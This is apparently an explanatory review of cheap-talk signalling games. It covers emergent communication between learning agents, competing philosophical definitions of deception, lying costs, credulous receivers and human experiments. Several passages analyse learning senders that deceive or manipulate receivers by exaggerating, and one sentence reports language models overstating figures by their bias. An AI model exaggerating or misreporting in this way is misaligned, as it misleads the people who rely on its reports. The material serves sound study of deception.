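Whether real training produces such a rotation depends on the learning rates and the length of training. Low final losses don't show whether a rotation occurred or, without a benchmark, whether the agents communicated as much as an equilibrium would allow. The experiment therefore supports neither the partition hypothesis nor its rivals, though it does show that learning need not end in babbling.

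### When only one side gains

Noukhovitch and colleagues call an exchange "communication" only if both agents end up better off than they would be without messages, and "manipulation" if one agent benefits from the messages at the other's expense. In the circle game, the sender is the agent that ends up worse off.

A sender can learn to reveal information that harms it, as the four-message example shows. At a gap of 120°, the sender can always pick the message whose current answer is nearest its own target, which reduces its loss to 22.5°. But the receiver can infer the target from this choice. Once the receiver has adjusted, the sender's loss is 120°, which is worse than the 90° it would get by staying silent. The sender then finds a better message, and the receiver adjusts again. Each change lowers the sender's loss at first, but a receiver that adapts quickly gets nearly all the benefit.

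If the receiver is slow to adapt, the positions reverse. While it still uses its old answers, it loses 120° and would do better to ignore the messages. Either side can therefore have the advantage under the same payoffs, depending on which adapted more recently.

In the standard Crawford–Sobel game, the sender can't lose in this way to a receiver that replies optimally, because better information reduces both sides' average losses equally. On the circle, an uninformed receiver is not systematically wrong from the sender's point of view, so the sender can lose by informing it. Results about harm to the sender on the circle therefore shouldn't be applied to the standard game.

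Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerges there only if both agents benefit from it. When they changed the game slightly, competing agents did learn to communicate. The agents were still selfish and still learned independently, so this is good evidence that the earlier failure came from what the game rewarded.

### Signals that nobody uses

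In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show that neural agents can have positive signalling without positive listening, so that a sender's messages carry information but the receiver ignores them. Positive signalling means that the messages depend on what the sender sees or is about to do, and positive listening means that they change the receiver's behaviour.

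In an experiment by Lowe and colleagues, two agents see the same pair of payoff tables, exchange messages and then act at the same time. When the tables were the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. They settled on one action in games where their interests partly agreed, and cycled between actions in zero-sum games. When the researchers drew new tables at random for every round, the agents' messages predicted their next actions, which looks like an agent announcing its plans.

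To check this, Lowe and colleagues replaced every message an agent received with a random symbol. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions was as strong as before, even though the agents could no longer communicate. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's messages and its actions. These values aren't normalised, so they can't be compared with the 0-to-1 measure used for the tabular learners.

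| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show why this happens. Each agent used one network to produce both its actions and its messages, with a separate output for each. The shared layers had learned to sort the payoff tables by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output reflected that sorting. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, the link between the two nearly vanished.

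Lowe and colleagues also measured listening directly by changing the message an agent received, holding everything else fixed, and recording how its action probabilities changed. This measure, the causal influence of communication, was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the games with two actions and in 99.9% of those with eight.

There was also little to communicate in this game. Both agents could see all the payoffs, and a network trained to predict an agent's action did about as well without that agent's message. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender has information that the receiver can get only from the sender. The example illustrates a problem with measuring communication more than it shows that competing agents ignore messages.

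Removing the channel after training is also a poor test of communication. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop even if the messages carried no information. Lowe and colleagues recommend training new agents without a channel and comparing their rewards with those of agents trained with one.

Listening is easy to detect in a sender–receiver game because the message is the receiver's only information. If its action varies with the message, it is listening. But none of the measures of signalling or listening show whether the receiver benefits, since a receiver who follows an outdated code scores highly on both. Determining this requires comparing each side's payoff with what it would get without messages, as Noukhovitch and colleagues do. The comparison should preferably be made at many points during training, because an average over a changing code can hide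 periods in which one side loses.

### What gradient training changes

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so neighbouring states could be more likely to get the same message than they are with a tabular learner. The shared weights could also prevent the sender from changing its message in just the few states where a change would increase its reward.

Shared weights matter most for unused messages. When a network stops receiving a message, its reply to that message drifts as it trains on the others, in a direction that depends on the architecture. In Condorelli and Furlan's tables the reply stays fixed, while in Calvano and colleagues' model it jumps to 0.5. It is therefore hard to predict from either study whether the code between two neural networks would settle or cycle.

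The type of channel also affects whether the agents learn separately. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that if agents exchange continuous vectors, training signals can pass from one agent's network into the other's, and the pair in effect becomes a single large network. With discrete symbols, training signals stop at the channel, and each agent treats the other as part of its environment. Discrete symbols are the right choice for studying conflict, because if the receiver's errors could adjust the sender's weights, the sender would learn to serve the receiver's interests as well as its own.

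With discrete symbols, the sender usually learns by a rule called REINFORCE, which both Cao and Lowe and their colleagues used. After sending message $m$ in state $\theta$ and receiving reward $r$, it changes its weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(m \mid \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi_w(m \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the message and $\bar r$ is a baseline, roughly the reward it expected. Messages that did better than the baseline become more likely.

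This signal is very noisy at the start. Suppose an untrained receiver answers two messages with points only 2° apart on the circle. Choosing the better message then reduces the sender's loss by at most 2°, but the loss ranges from 0° to 180° depending on the target's position, with a standard deviation of 52°. If the baseline is a simple average, the sender must try each message several thousand times to detect the difference reliably. A tabular learner avoids this problem because it compares messages within the same state. A network can get much of the same benefit from a baseline that depends on the state. Lowe and colleagues used one based on what the agent observes, whereas Cao and colleagues used a running average.

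Noise can also end communication early. If a few lucky rewards make one symbol dominant, the receiver rarely trains on the others, and the sender becomes less likely to discover that they could be useful. Researchers usually add a bonus for randomness to delay this. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents had such a bonus and still ended up repeating one symbol, although they had little to gain in that game from doing otherwise. When agents stop communicating, the result looks like babbling, but the cause may be poor training. An easy check is to train the same networks with identical interests. Cao and colleagues did this with their prosocial agents, which did learn to use the symbols.

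Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, made learning easier by building in tendencies to signal and to listen. When agents compete, however, a bonus for informative messages changes the sender's interests, so a sender that becomes informative under the bonus doesn't show us what it would have learned from its own payoffs. Turning the bonus off later and continuing to train would be a fairer test.

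### Competition between teams is a different question

Some work with "competitive" in the title involves no conflict between sender and receiver. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, paired an agent that asks about an object's colour, shape or style with one that sees the object and answers. The two always receive the same reward, and they compete against a second pair doing the same kind of task. A team that fails while the other succeeds receives a penalty ten times as large as usual, and in some versions the teams can overhear each other.

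The winning team's accuracy on new objects rose to 78% in the best version. Single teams without a rival reached 46%, and the better of two teams trained separately reached 58%. But the losing team in the best version managed only 28%. Averaged over both teams, the seven competitive versions range from 44% to 58%, compared with 48% for the separately trained pair. Liang and colleagues accept that the losing team helps the winner at its own expense. (They also stop training when the first team gets everything right, which leaves the other team less time to catch up.)

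Rivalry between teams may well encourage better languages within them. But no sender in this experiment wants its own receiver to act differently, so the results don't show what happens when one does.

### The test that would settle more

None of these experiments uses the Crawford–Sobel game. The circle game comes closest, but joining the ends of the line removes the partitions. Most research on emergent communication has studied agents with shared goals. The agents share their reward in the representative simulations that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, and *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines the whole field in terms of collaborative tasks. In later mixed-motive work, Lin, Li and colleagues use obedience constraints that change how the sender learns, so their results don't show what two ordinary selfish learners would do.

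A direct test would take little compute. Two small networks could play the game on the line at $b = 0.1$ with three messages, after a trial at $b = 0$ to confirm that they can learn to communicate at all. The benchmarks for the receiver's average loss are 0.083 for babbling, 0.031 for the two-interval equilibrium and 0.022 for the idealised three-message cycle. Researchers would need to save both networks every few thousand rounds and plot the cutoffs and the receiver's reply to each message, including any that the sender has stopped using. They should also keep exploration and learning rates above zero long after the losses level off. Otherwise, a code might appear to have settled only because the agents have stopped learning.

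## When is a changing pattern of messages deceptive?

In the Crawford–Sobel game, a changing code deceives the receiver on average only while the receiver lags behind the sender's current use of the messages. This conclusion depends on the definition of deception. Even the stable codes that Crawford and Sobel predicted are deceptive under the best-known definition.

In this literature, a sender can deceive without lying or intending to deceive. Lying requires words with an accepted meaning, which learners that start from scratch don't have, and a Q-learner or a firefly has no intentions about anyone's beliefs.

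### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, measures the information in a message by how much the message changes the probabilities of the states. The book, published in 2010, uses this measure to define deception, and Fallis and Lewis quote and examine the definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A message misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It deceives if this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. As Fallis and Lewis read him, Skyrms compares each side's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the state.

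In the two-state game from the section on evolution, the state is "high" 40% of the time, the receiver wants its act to match the state, and the sender always prefers the high act. Suppose the sender says "high" in every high state and in a quarter of the low ones. After hearing "high", the receiver gives the high state a probability of 0.4/0.55, or 73%, and chooses the high act.

If the state is low, the message lowers the probability of the true state from 60% to 27%. The sender earns 1 instead of 0.8 and the receiver earns 0 instead of 1, so the message is deceptive. The same message is accurate when the state is high, so the definition applies to the use of a message in a particular state rather than to the message itself.

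### Does a coarse code deceive?

With three or more states the definition becomes controversial. Skyrms's own example has three equally likely states and these payoffs, with the sender's first:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. The receiver responds to the shared message with act 3. In state 1, the shared message raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half. The sender gets 10 and the receiver gets 8, whereas if the receiver knew the state, the sender would get 2 and the receiver 10. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and he used a variant of the game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception can be an equilibrium.

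Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the shared message is true. It means "state 1 or state 2", which is less than the sender knows, but saying less than one knows isn't deception.

The objection matters for the Crawford–Sobel game because every partition code pools states in this way. In the two-interval code at $b = 0.1$, the receiver's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. The sender does better than it would with a fully informed receiver whenever the action is above the state by less than 0.2, which happens for states below 0.15 and between 0.45 and 0.65. Under Skyrms's definition, the sender is therefore deceptive in 35% of states, even though this is an equilibrium in which the receiver understands the code perfectly and loses much less than under babbling.

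Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's test for misinformation is at fault. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from a third to a half, exactly as in Skyrms's example. Because the probability of the wrong cup has risen, by Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, even though you have clearly learned something.

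One proposal is that a message misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. Formal epistemologists disagree about how to measure accuracy, but their measures give the same result in the cup example and many others. If the states are equally likely, a message that only rules some of them out never misleads by this test, so partition codes pass it.

Fallis and Lewis also change the test for the sender's gain. The gain has to explain why the sender keeps sending the message, since otherwise the receiver may have been misled by accident. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading message and would get 0 if the receiver were fully informed. But the sender would get 12 from another message, and the average payoff in that state is 4.5, so replicator dynamics would make the misleading message rarer. Fallis and Lewis don't require the receiver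 to end up worse off, because people sometimes deceive others for their own good.

But accurate probabilities don't guarantee a better action. In state 0.4, the two-interval code leads the receiver to play 0.65, which is farther from the state than the 0.5 it would have played if it had ignored the message. The message also leads to a worse action in every other state between 0.3 and 0.575. Martínez remarks in *Deception as Cooperation* that a distorted picture of the payoffs may matter more to a receiver than a distorted picture of the probabilities.

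### Uses that would undermine the code

Godfrey-Smith instead asks what keeps a signal in use. A vervet monkey's alarm call works because monkeys usually give it when there is a predator. A male who gives the call to disrupt a rival's arrival relies on those honest calls, and if false ones became common, other monkeys would stop responding. Godfrey-Smith calls such uses non-maintaining and treats them as the deceptive ones. In Skyrms's three-state equilibrium, by contrast, the uses in states 1 and 2 support the code equally.

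This fits the animal examples well but may not cover every case. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. Fallis and Lewis dispute at least one of these examples, though they agree that a signal can deceive without undermining itself.

Firefly mimicry is a harder case for Fallis and Lewis. Females of one species copy the mating signal of another and eat the males who respond. Suppose that on a given night there is a 15% chance that a mate is nearby, a 5% chance that a predator is, and an 80% chance that neither is. When the mimicry is new, males take the signal to mean a mate, so a predator's signal lowers the probability they assign to the truth, that a predator is nearby, from 5% to 0.

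Once the males have adapted, the signal indicates a mate with probability 75% and a predator with probability 25%. This is the same three-to-one ratio as without the signal, which only rules out the possibility that neither is present. Fallis and Lewis accept that the mimic then no longer deceives. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* questions whether the deception can end merely because the males have "priced in" the predators. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later offered a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

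### Judging the whole code

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez accepts that functional definitions like Skyrms's capture part of what people mean by deception. He objects to calling the sender a manipulator based on single messages, because both players care about the whole mapping from states to acts.

Skyrms's game has a second equilibrium, in which the sender uses one message for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3. The receiver then always gets 10, and the sender gets only 2 in states 1 and 2. Martínez argues that if the sender manipulates the receiver in the first equilibrium, the receiver manipulates the sender in the second.

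| Arrangement | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that favours the sender | 10 | 8.67 |
| Halfway compromise | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Equilibrium that favours the receiver | 4.67 | 10 |

The compromise in the middle row can also involve deceptive messages. One way to achieve it is for the sender to choose a message that leads to act 3 and send it in 70% of cases in state 1 and 30% of cases in state 2. In state 2, this message lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 30%, so it is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test as well as Skyrms's. Yet the compromise gives each player exactly half of what is in dispute.

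Self-interested learners wouldn't stay at this compromise, because the sender would gain by always sending that message in state 2. The example shows that a misleading message can be part of a fair arrangement, but it doesn't show that learning would produce such an arrangement.

### A sender that keeps inflating

In a Crawford–Sobel game with $b = 0.1$ and 21 states spaced 0.05 apart, the players start with full revelation, so the sender loses 0.01 in every state and the receiver loses nothing. In the next round, the sender in each state uses the message for the next state up, but the receiver still assumes that each message means what it meant in the previous round.

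In state 0.5, the receiver hears "0.55" and plays 0.55. The action is 0.05 too high for the receiver and still 0.05 too low for the sender, so each loses 0.0025. (In state 1 there is no higher message to send, and nothing changes.)

This is deception by Skyrms's definition and by Fallis and Lewis's. The receiver now gives the true state a probability of 0, and the sender has a clear incentive to continue. It also fits Godfrey-Smith's description, because the receiver will abandon the old meanings if the exaggeration goes on. Fallis and Lewis also discuss Gregory McWhirter's definition, under which a sender deceives when it profits from using a signal differently from the population whose habits the receiver has learned. Here the sender's own past behaviour takes the place of the population.

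Being deceived in this way is worse for the receiver than hearing the truth, but the receiver still loses only a tenth of the 0.025 that it would lose in the best partition equilibrium on this grid. The action also lies exactly halfway between the two players' ideals, where a mediator who cared equally about their losses would put it.

If the receiver updates at once, it takes "0.55" to mean 0.5 and plays 0.5. The losses return to 0.01 and 0, except at the top of the range, where the message "1" now covers both 0.95 and 1.

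The general relationship comes from expanding the squared losses. Let $L_S$ and $L_R$ be the average losses and $\delta$ the average amount by which the action exceeds the state. Then

$$L_S = L_R + b^2 - 2b\delta.$$

If the receiver is up to date, as in Calvano and colleagues' model, the errors cancel and $\delta = 0$. The sender then can't gain on average at the receiver's expense, even if the code keeps changing. With the one-round lag, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the last term lowers the sender's loss by 0.01.

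An up-to-date receiver can still be misled in a single round. Suppose the sender has only begun to exaggerate: it always sends "0.45" in state 0.45 and sends it 3% of the time in state 0.4. After hearing "0.45", the receiver lowers its probability for state 0.4 from 4.8% to 2.9%. The message therefore misleads the receiver when the state is 0.4, though the receiver already allows for these rare exaggerations by playing slightly below 0.45.

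If the sender moves up by one message every round and the receiver stays a fixed number of rounds behind, the losses away from the top of the range are as follows.

| Rounds behind | Action too high by | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.1225 |

The receiver would lose 0.092 under babbling on this grid, so listening becomes worse than ignoring the messages only when the lag reaches seven rounds. A sender that responds to its own payoffs would not go that far, because it wants the action to be only 0.1 higher than is best for the receiver, who then loses 0.01. By the same reasoning, if the bias is below about 0.3, trusting a sender that gets exactly the action it wants is no worse for the receiver than babbling.

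### When the receiver does worse than under babbling

In one variant that Condorelli and Furlan simulated, the six states become steadily less likely from the lowest to the highest. In this variant, the receiver nevertheless did worse than under babbling, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan write that the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver even though this should be impossible in theory.

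The June 2024 version of the paper tentatively suggests that the receiver sometimes has several optimal actions. This could explain why the sender gains, since the receiver might settle on the higher of two actions that are equally good for the receiver. But it can't explain the receiver's loss, because a receiver can always ignore the messages, so every optimal reply gives it at least the babbling payoff.

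Exact ties may not arise. In the simplest case of a steady fall, where the six probabilities are in the ratio 6:5:4:3:2:1, no group of neighbouring states has an average exactly halfway between two of the 11 available actions.

The receiver's replies must therefore have been suboptimal, which suggests incomplete learning. The equation above also implies that its actions were higher on average than under babbling, since otherwise the sender could not have gained while the receiver lost. One possible cause is that the receiver seldom gets messages about high states. With the probabilities just mentioned, state 1 occurs in about 5% of rounds instead of 17%. If the sender starts using a high message in lower states, the receiver may not have enough experience to lower its reply before exploration ends. It would then keep responding to the message's old meaning, much like the lagging receiver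 above.

This would also explain why Condorelli and Furlan report no such loss when high states are more likely. But it is a conjecture, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that play was close to equilibrium in every variant. If the possible gain from a best reply is as small here as in the main game, the receiver's shortfall is at most about 1% of its babbling loss.

Slower cooling would be a good test of whether incomplete learning caused the shortfall. If it did, the shortfall should shrink, because longer exploration brought play closer to equilibrium in the main game. A shortfall that didn't shrink would mean the receiver's replies need a different explanation.

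### Can deception last?

Receivers who can learn to ignore messages will keep listening only if their average payoff from listening is at least as high as from the best fixed action. In the continuous Crawford–Sobel game, this means their average loss can be no more than 0.083. In the two-state example, the two payoffs are equal when the sender lies in two thirds of low states.

The deception can last only if something also stops the sender from lying more. In the two-state example, nothing stops the sender, so the code eventually collapses.

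Fallis and Lewis give an equilibrium of Skyrms's three-state game in which deception lasts. In state 1, the sender uses message 1 in 7/9 of cases and message 2 in the rest. In state 2, it reverses these proportions, and in state 3 it always uses message 3. Message 1 is misleading in state 2 because it lowers the probability of the true state from 33% to 22%. The receiver responds to both message 1 and message 2 with act 3 and earns 8.67 on average, compared with 6.67 without messages. The sender already gets the maximum of 10 in every state, so it has no reason to lie more often.

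That example involves no lag, so the link between deception and lag doesn't hold in every game. It holds on average in the Crawford–Sobel game because the sender's bias is constant and losses are quadratic.

When a code never settles, how well the receiver does depends on how it learns. A receiver that knows only the long-run average state behind each message can't do worse than babbling over a whole cycle, since at worst it learns to give every message the same reply. A receiver that relies on the most recent meanings can do worse. If two messages swapped meanings every round, it would misread them every time. In the Crawford–Sobel game with a small bias, the swaps would also hurt the sender, so a payoff-driven sender has no reason to make them. The danger is greater when interests are more strongly opposed.

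## What changes when messages already have meanings?

Once messages have meanings, a sender can lie and a receiver can be too trusting. A shared language helps people start communicating, but it doesn't stop a biased sender from exaggerating, which causes the words to drift from their original meanings. Even so, people in experiments tend to reveal more information than equilibrium allows. In a 2026 test based on the Crawford–Sobel game, language models revealed almost all their information, although they overstated the number they reported by the amount of their bias.

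### Lying costs and credulous receivers

In most of the models so far, messages have no built-in meaning and mean only what the sender uses them for. To add a literal meaning, a modeller can let the sender choose any number as a message and treat the message 0.4 as the claim that the state is 0.4. This addition makes no difference if the players care only about the action and know each other's strategies. The literal meaning matters only if it affects somebody's payoff or behaviour.

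One way to do this is to make lying costly. Suppose that sending message $m$ in state $\theta$ gives the sender

$$-(y-\theta-b)^2 - k(m-\theta)^2,$$

where $k$ sets the cost of lying. Assume for simplicity that states and messages have no upper or lower limit, and that the sender always reports the state plus an exaggeration $s$. A receiver who knows this subtracts $s$ and learns the state exactly. If the sender raises its report slightly, it gains at a rate of $2b$ because the action moves closer to its ideal, but its lying cost rises at a rate of $2ks$. The two balance at $s = b/k$.

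With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.5$, the sender adds 0.2 to every state. The receiver loses nothing, while the sender loses 0.01 from the action and 0.02 from lying. If $k$ falls to 0.25, the exaggeration grows to 0.4 and the loss from lying to 0.04. A lower penalty for lying therefore leaves the sender worse off, because the receiver expects more exaggeration.

The other way is to assume that a share $q$ of receivers take every message at face value. The same kind of calculation gives $s = b/q$. If a quarter of receivers are credulous and $b = 0.1$, the sender adds 0.4. Sophisticated receivers still learn the state, but credulous ones choose an action that is 0.4 too high and lose 0.16, about twice the babbling loss in the standard game. Their action is 0.3 higher than the sender wants. The sender would prefer to exaggerate less to them, but it can't tell them apart from the sophisticated receivers,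 who subtract 0.4 from whatever they hear.

In their survey of cheap-talk experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) credit Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani with showing that such fully revealing equilibria exist when states have no upper limit, and describe the result as language inflation. When states and messages stop at 1, a sender who adds 0.2 to each report can't do so for states above 0.8, so some of the highest states have to share a message.

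Literal meaning also makes lying possible in an ordinary partition equilibrium. Suppose that at $b = 0.1$ the sender says "the state is 1" whenever the state is above 0.3. Blume, Lai and Lim point out that this would be a straightforward way to ask for the highest action, and almost every such message is false. The receiver correctly infers that the state is above 0.3 and plays 0.65. Blume, Lai and Lim also give Joel Sobel's definition of deception, under which a sender deceives if a different message would have led to a better action for the receiver. Here the sender deceives only in states between 0.3 and 0.4, where the receiver would do better with 0.15, the action it plays after the other message. The sender therefore lies in nearly 70% of states but deceives in only 10%.

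### What a shared vocabulary does to a learning sender

Calvano and colleagues repeated their simulations with either a small penalty for departing from the natural message or a share of credulous receivers. The same learning patterns appeared, but the learner settled on the natural vocabulary. They suggest that this would make the code easier for credulous receivers to understand.

A small lying cost can determine which words the sender uses, because it breaks the tie between codes that differ only in their words. But it doesn't remove the sender's incentive to change its code. In the earlier three-message example at $b = 0.1$, switching to the spare message in state 0.35 raises the sender's payoff by 0.0375, so a lying cost below that amount doesn't prevent the switch.

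A larger penalty for lying could make honesty an equilibrium. If there is a message for every state and the receiver believes them all, an honest sender loses $b^2$. A lie can at best reduce this loss to zero, so a fixed penalty of $b^2$ for any false message removes the incentive to lie. At $b = 0.1$ that penalty is only 0.01. Calvano and colleagues' brief account doesn't give the size of the penalty they used, or describe how close the messages stayed to their literal meanings while the code cycled. A code whose messages rotate through the states can match those literal meanings only approximately.

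In their paper, silence also has a natural meaning. A credulous receiver who hears nothing assumes there is no news and chooses the action that is best without information. When interests are aligned, a learner that may stay silent quickly finds that silence is the best message in the middle state.

Even for rational players, a shared language can make an equilibrium less stable. Joseph Farrell argued that the receiver should believe an unexpected statement if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. The statement "the state is above 0.633" meets this condition in the two-interval code at $b = 0.1$. A receiver who believed it would play about 0.817. Senders above 0.633 prefer this to the 0.65 they would otherwise get, while senders below 0.633 would not gain. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, no equilibrium passes Farrell's test in a Crawford–Sobel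 game where informative communication is possible.

An unused message causes a similar problem for a learning sender, except that its meaning comes from random exploration instead of the language. Farrell's argument doesn't describe what players do next, so it doesn't show that people or programs would cycle.

### How people build a code from nothing

People can learn fairly quickly to communicate with symbols that have no prior meaning when their interests agree. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which six senders and six receivers were randomly paired in each of 20 rounds. The game had two states, two messages and two actions, and players could see how all senders had used the messages in earlier rounds. Across 15 repetitions of the experiment, 48% of pairs in the first round got the result that a working code would produce, which is no better than chance. The share rose to 74%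 by round 10 and 95% by round 20.

The shared record of past messages helped a lot. In a later experiment without it, about 80% of pairs communicated successfully after 60 rounds. With three states, only three of ten groups reached a perfect code. The others often improved without settling on an equilibrium, so their codes looked more like a partly learned language than the coarse codes the theory predicts.

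### Four games with increasing conflict

In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001) studied what happens when interests diverge, using games with three states and five actions. Three actions are each best for the receiver in a different state, a fourth is best if the receiver knows only that the state is 1 or 2, and the fifth is best if the receiver has no information. In some sessions the messages had no prior meaning. In others they were the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the action labels and so served as recommendations.

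Six senders and six receivers again met in random pairs and kept their roles throughout. All groups first played 20 rounds of a game with common interests (Game 1), then 40 rounds of one of the other three games.

| Game | Does full revelation suit the sender? | States that the main prediction keeps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferred equilibrium in all three states | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Preferred equilibrium in two states | 3 from the other two |
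| 3 | Preferred equilibrium in one state | 3 from the other two |
| 4 | Not an equilibrium | 3 from the other two |

The prediction comes from partial common interest, the condition introduced in the section on babbling. It requires that, in every state, the sender prefers the actions that suit the group containing that state. In the version used here, no action may be a best reply for two different groups, and no finer division of the states may meet these requirements. The prediction is only that messages will separate the groups. It doesn't cover what senders reveal within a group or whether play reaches an equilibrium.

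Communication emerged in all four games, with and without prior meanings. In Games 2, 3 and 4, senders tended to distinguish state 3 from the other two, and more cleanly when the messages already had meanings. The 1997 working-paper version likewise rejects the hypothesis of no communication under all four sets of incentives. But Blume and colleagues warn that communication was not guaranteed, and that a group's early play influenced its eventual outcome.

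Partial common interest reliably predicted the form of communication, and the data never rejected its predictions about how incentives change behaviour. Selecting the most efficient equilibrium or applying Farrell's test worked in some games but not in others. Partial common interest was more reliable partly because it predicts less than these two methods do.

### Why some receivers stayed credulous

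In Game 4, the recommendations lost some of their original meaning but never became useless. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, most senders began by recommending the action best for themselves, though some occasionally recommended the one best for the receiver. By the end, almost all either recommended their own favourite action or sent the message used in another state to keep the receiver from identifying theirs.

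Senders in state 1 always got their favourite action in the last five rounds, even though no equilibrium of the game includes it. Senders in state 2 often sent the same message, but not often enough to make receivers distrust it. At other times they openly asked for the action they preferred, which revealed the state. Receivers could have used this information against them, but some followed the recommendation anyway, which Blume and colleagues call "sucker behavior".

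A smaller game from the survey has the same incentives and helps to explain why this pattern might last. The two states are equally likely, and the sender's payoff comes first:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that senders in state 1 always report state 1, and that senders in state 2 also report state 1 in a share $p$ of cases. A receiver who responds to this report with action 1 earns $3/(1+p)$ on average, compared with 2 from the safe action. The message can therefore remain quite useful despite some lying, since trusting it is worthwhile until $p$ exceeds one half.

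A sender in state 2 earns 1 by falsely claiming state 1. If it openly asks for the safe action, it earns 2 from a receiver who complies and −1 from one who exploits the information. Asking openly is better if more than two thirds of receivers comply. Enough credulous receivers can therefore make revealing state 2 worthwhile, which keeps the message for state 1 reliable. A receiver who learned to choose action 2 would earn 3 instead of 2, but if many did so, lying would spread and the code would fail. These payoffs are illustrative and aren't taken from the experiment, but they fit the behaviour in Game 4.

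The experiment lasted only 40 rounds after the common-interest phase, so it doesn't show that such credulity would survive thousands of rounds. A Q-learning receiver would lose this credulity, because once it has tried action 2 often enough, it will prefer that action whatever the message recommends.

### How much people reveal

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, used a game much closer to Crawford and Sobel's. The state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, the receiver chooses a whole number from 1 to 9, and the sender may name any set of states. Each player loses more points the further the action is from their ideal, with the distance raised to the power 1.4 in the main sessions. The sender's ideal action is the state plus $d$. The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for each of the four values of $d$ they tested,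 with $d$ also converted to a bias on the usual range from 0 to 1.

| $d$ | Equivalent bias | Groups of states | Predicted correlation of state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | Each state separate | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | {1, 3}, {5, 7, 9} | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.25 | {1}, {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | All together (babbling) | 0 |

As the theory predicts, subjects communicated less when the bias was larger, and average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But messages were more informative than in that equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. At $d = 4$, messages should have carried no information, yet they were correlated with states and actions.

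When a receiver got the message "5" at $d = 4$, the state was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%. The average state was 3.25. The message was usually false, but it removed about 17% of the receiver's uncertainty. A sender in state 1 wants the action 5, so many of these messages probably came from senders who named the action they wanted. Others came from honest senders in state 5.

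Cai and Wang explain this with several levels of strategic thinking, starting from literal meaning. At the lowest level, senders tell the truth and receivers believe it. At the next level, senders name their ideal action because they expect receivers to believe them, and receivers subtract the bias. Senders who expect this exaggerate further, and so on. About three quarters of subjects fitted one of these types. According to the survey, senders one and two levels above honesty were the most common.

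A mixture of types can also explain why average payoffs are close to equilibrium even though few players play equilibrium strategies. Some senders meet receivers who interpret them correctly, while others meet receivers who trust them too much or too little, and the resulting gains and losses roughly cancel out.

Cai and Wang also fitted a model in which players understand each other but choose with some random error, much as a softmax learner does. It explained the pattern fairly well, so literal meaning isn't the only possible explanation. A later eye-tracking experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer gives some support to the levels. Senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Blume, Lai and Lim note that the widening could reflect guilt or mental effort.

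These findings describe people as communicating too much relative to equilibrium, not slightly too little. (At $d = 0.5$ the equilibrium is full revelation, so any mistake there can only lower communication.)

Practice doesn't always make people less trusting. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds, but in an experiment by William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon, exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. That game had two senders with private biases, so the difference may come from the setting rather than the amount of practice.

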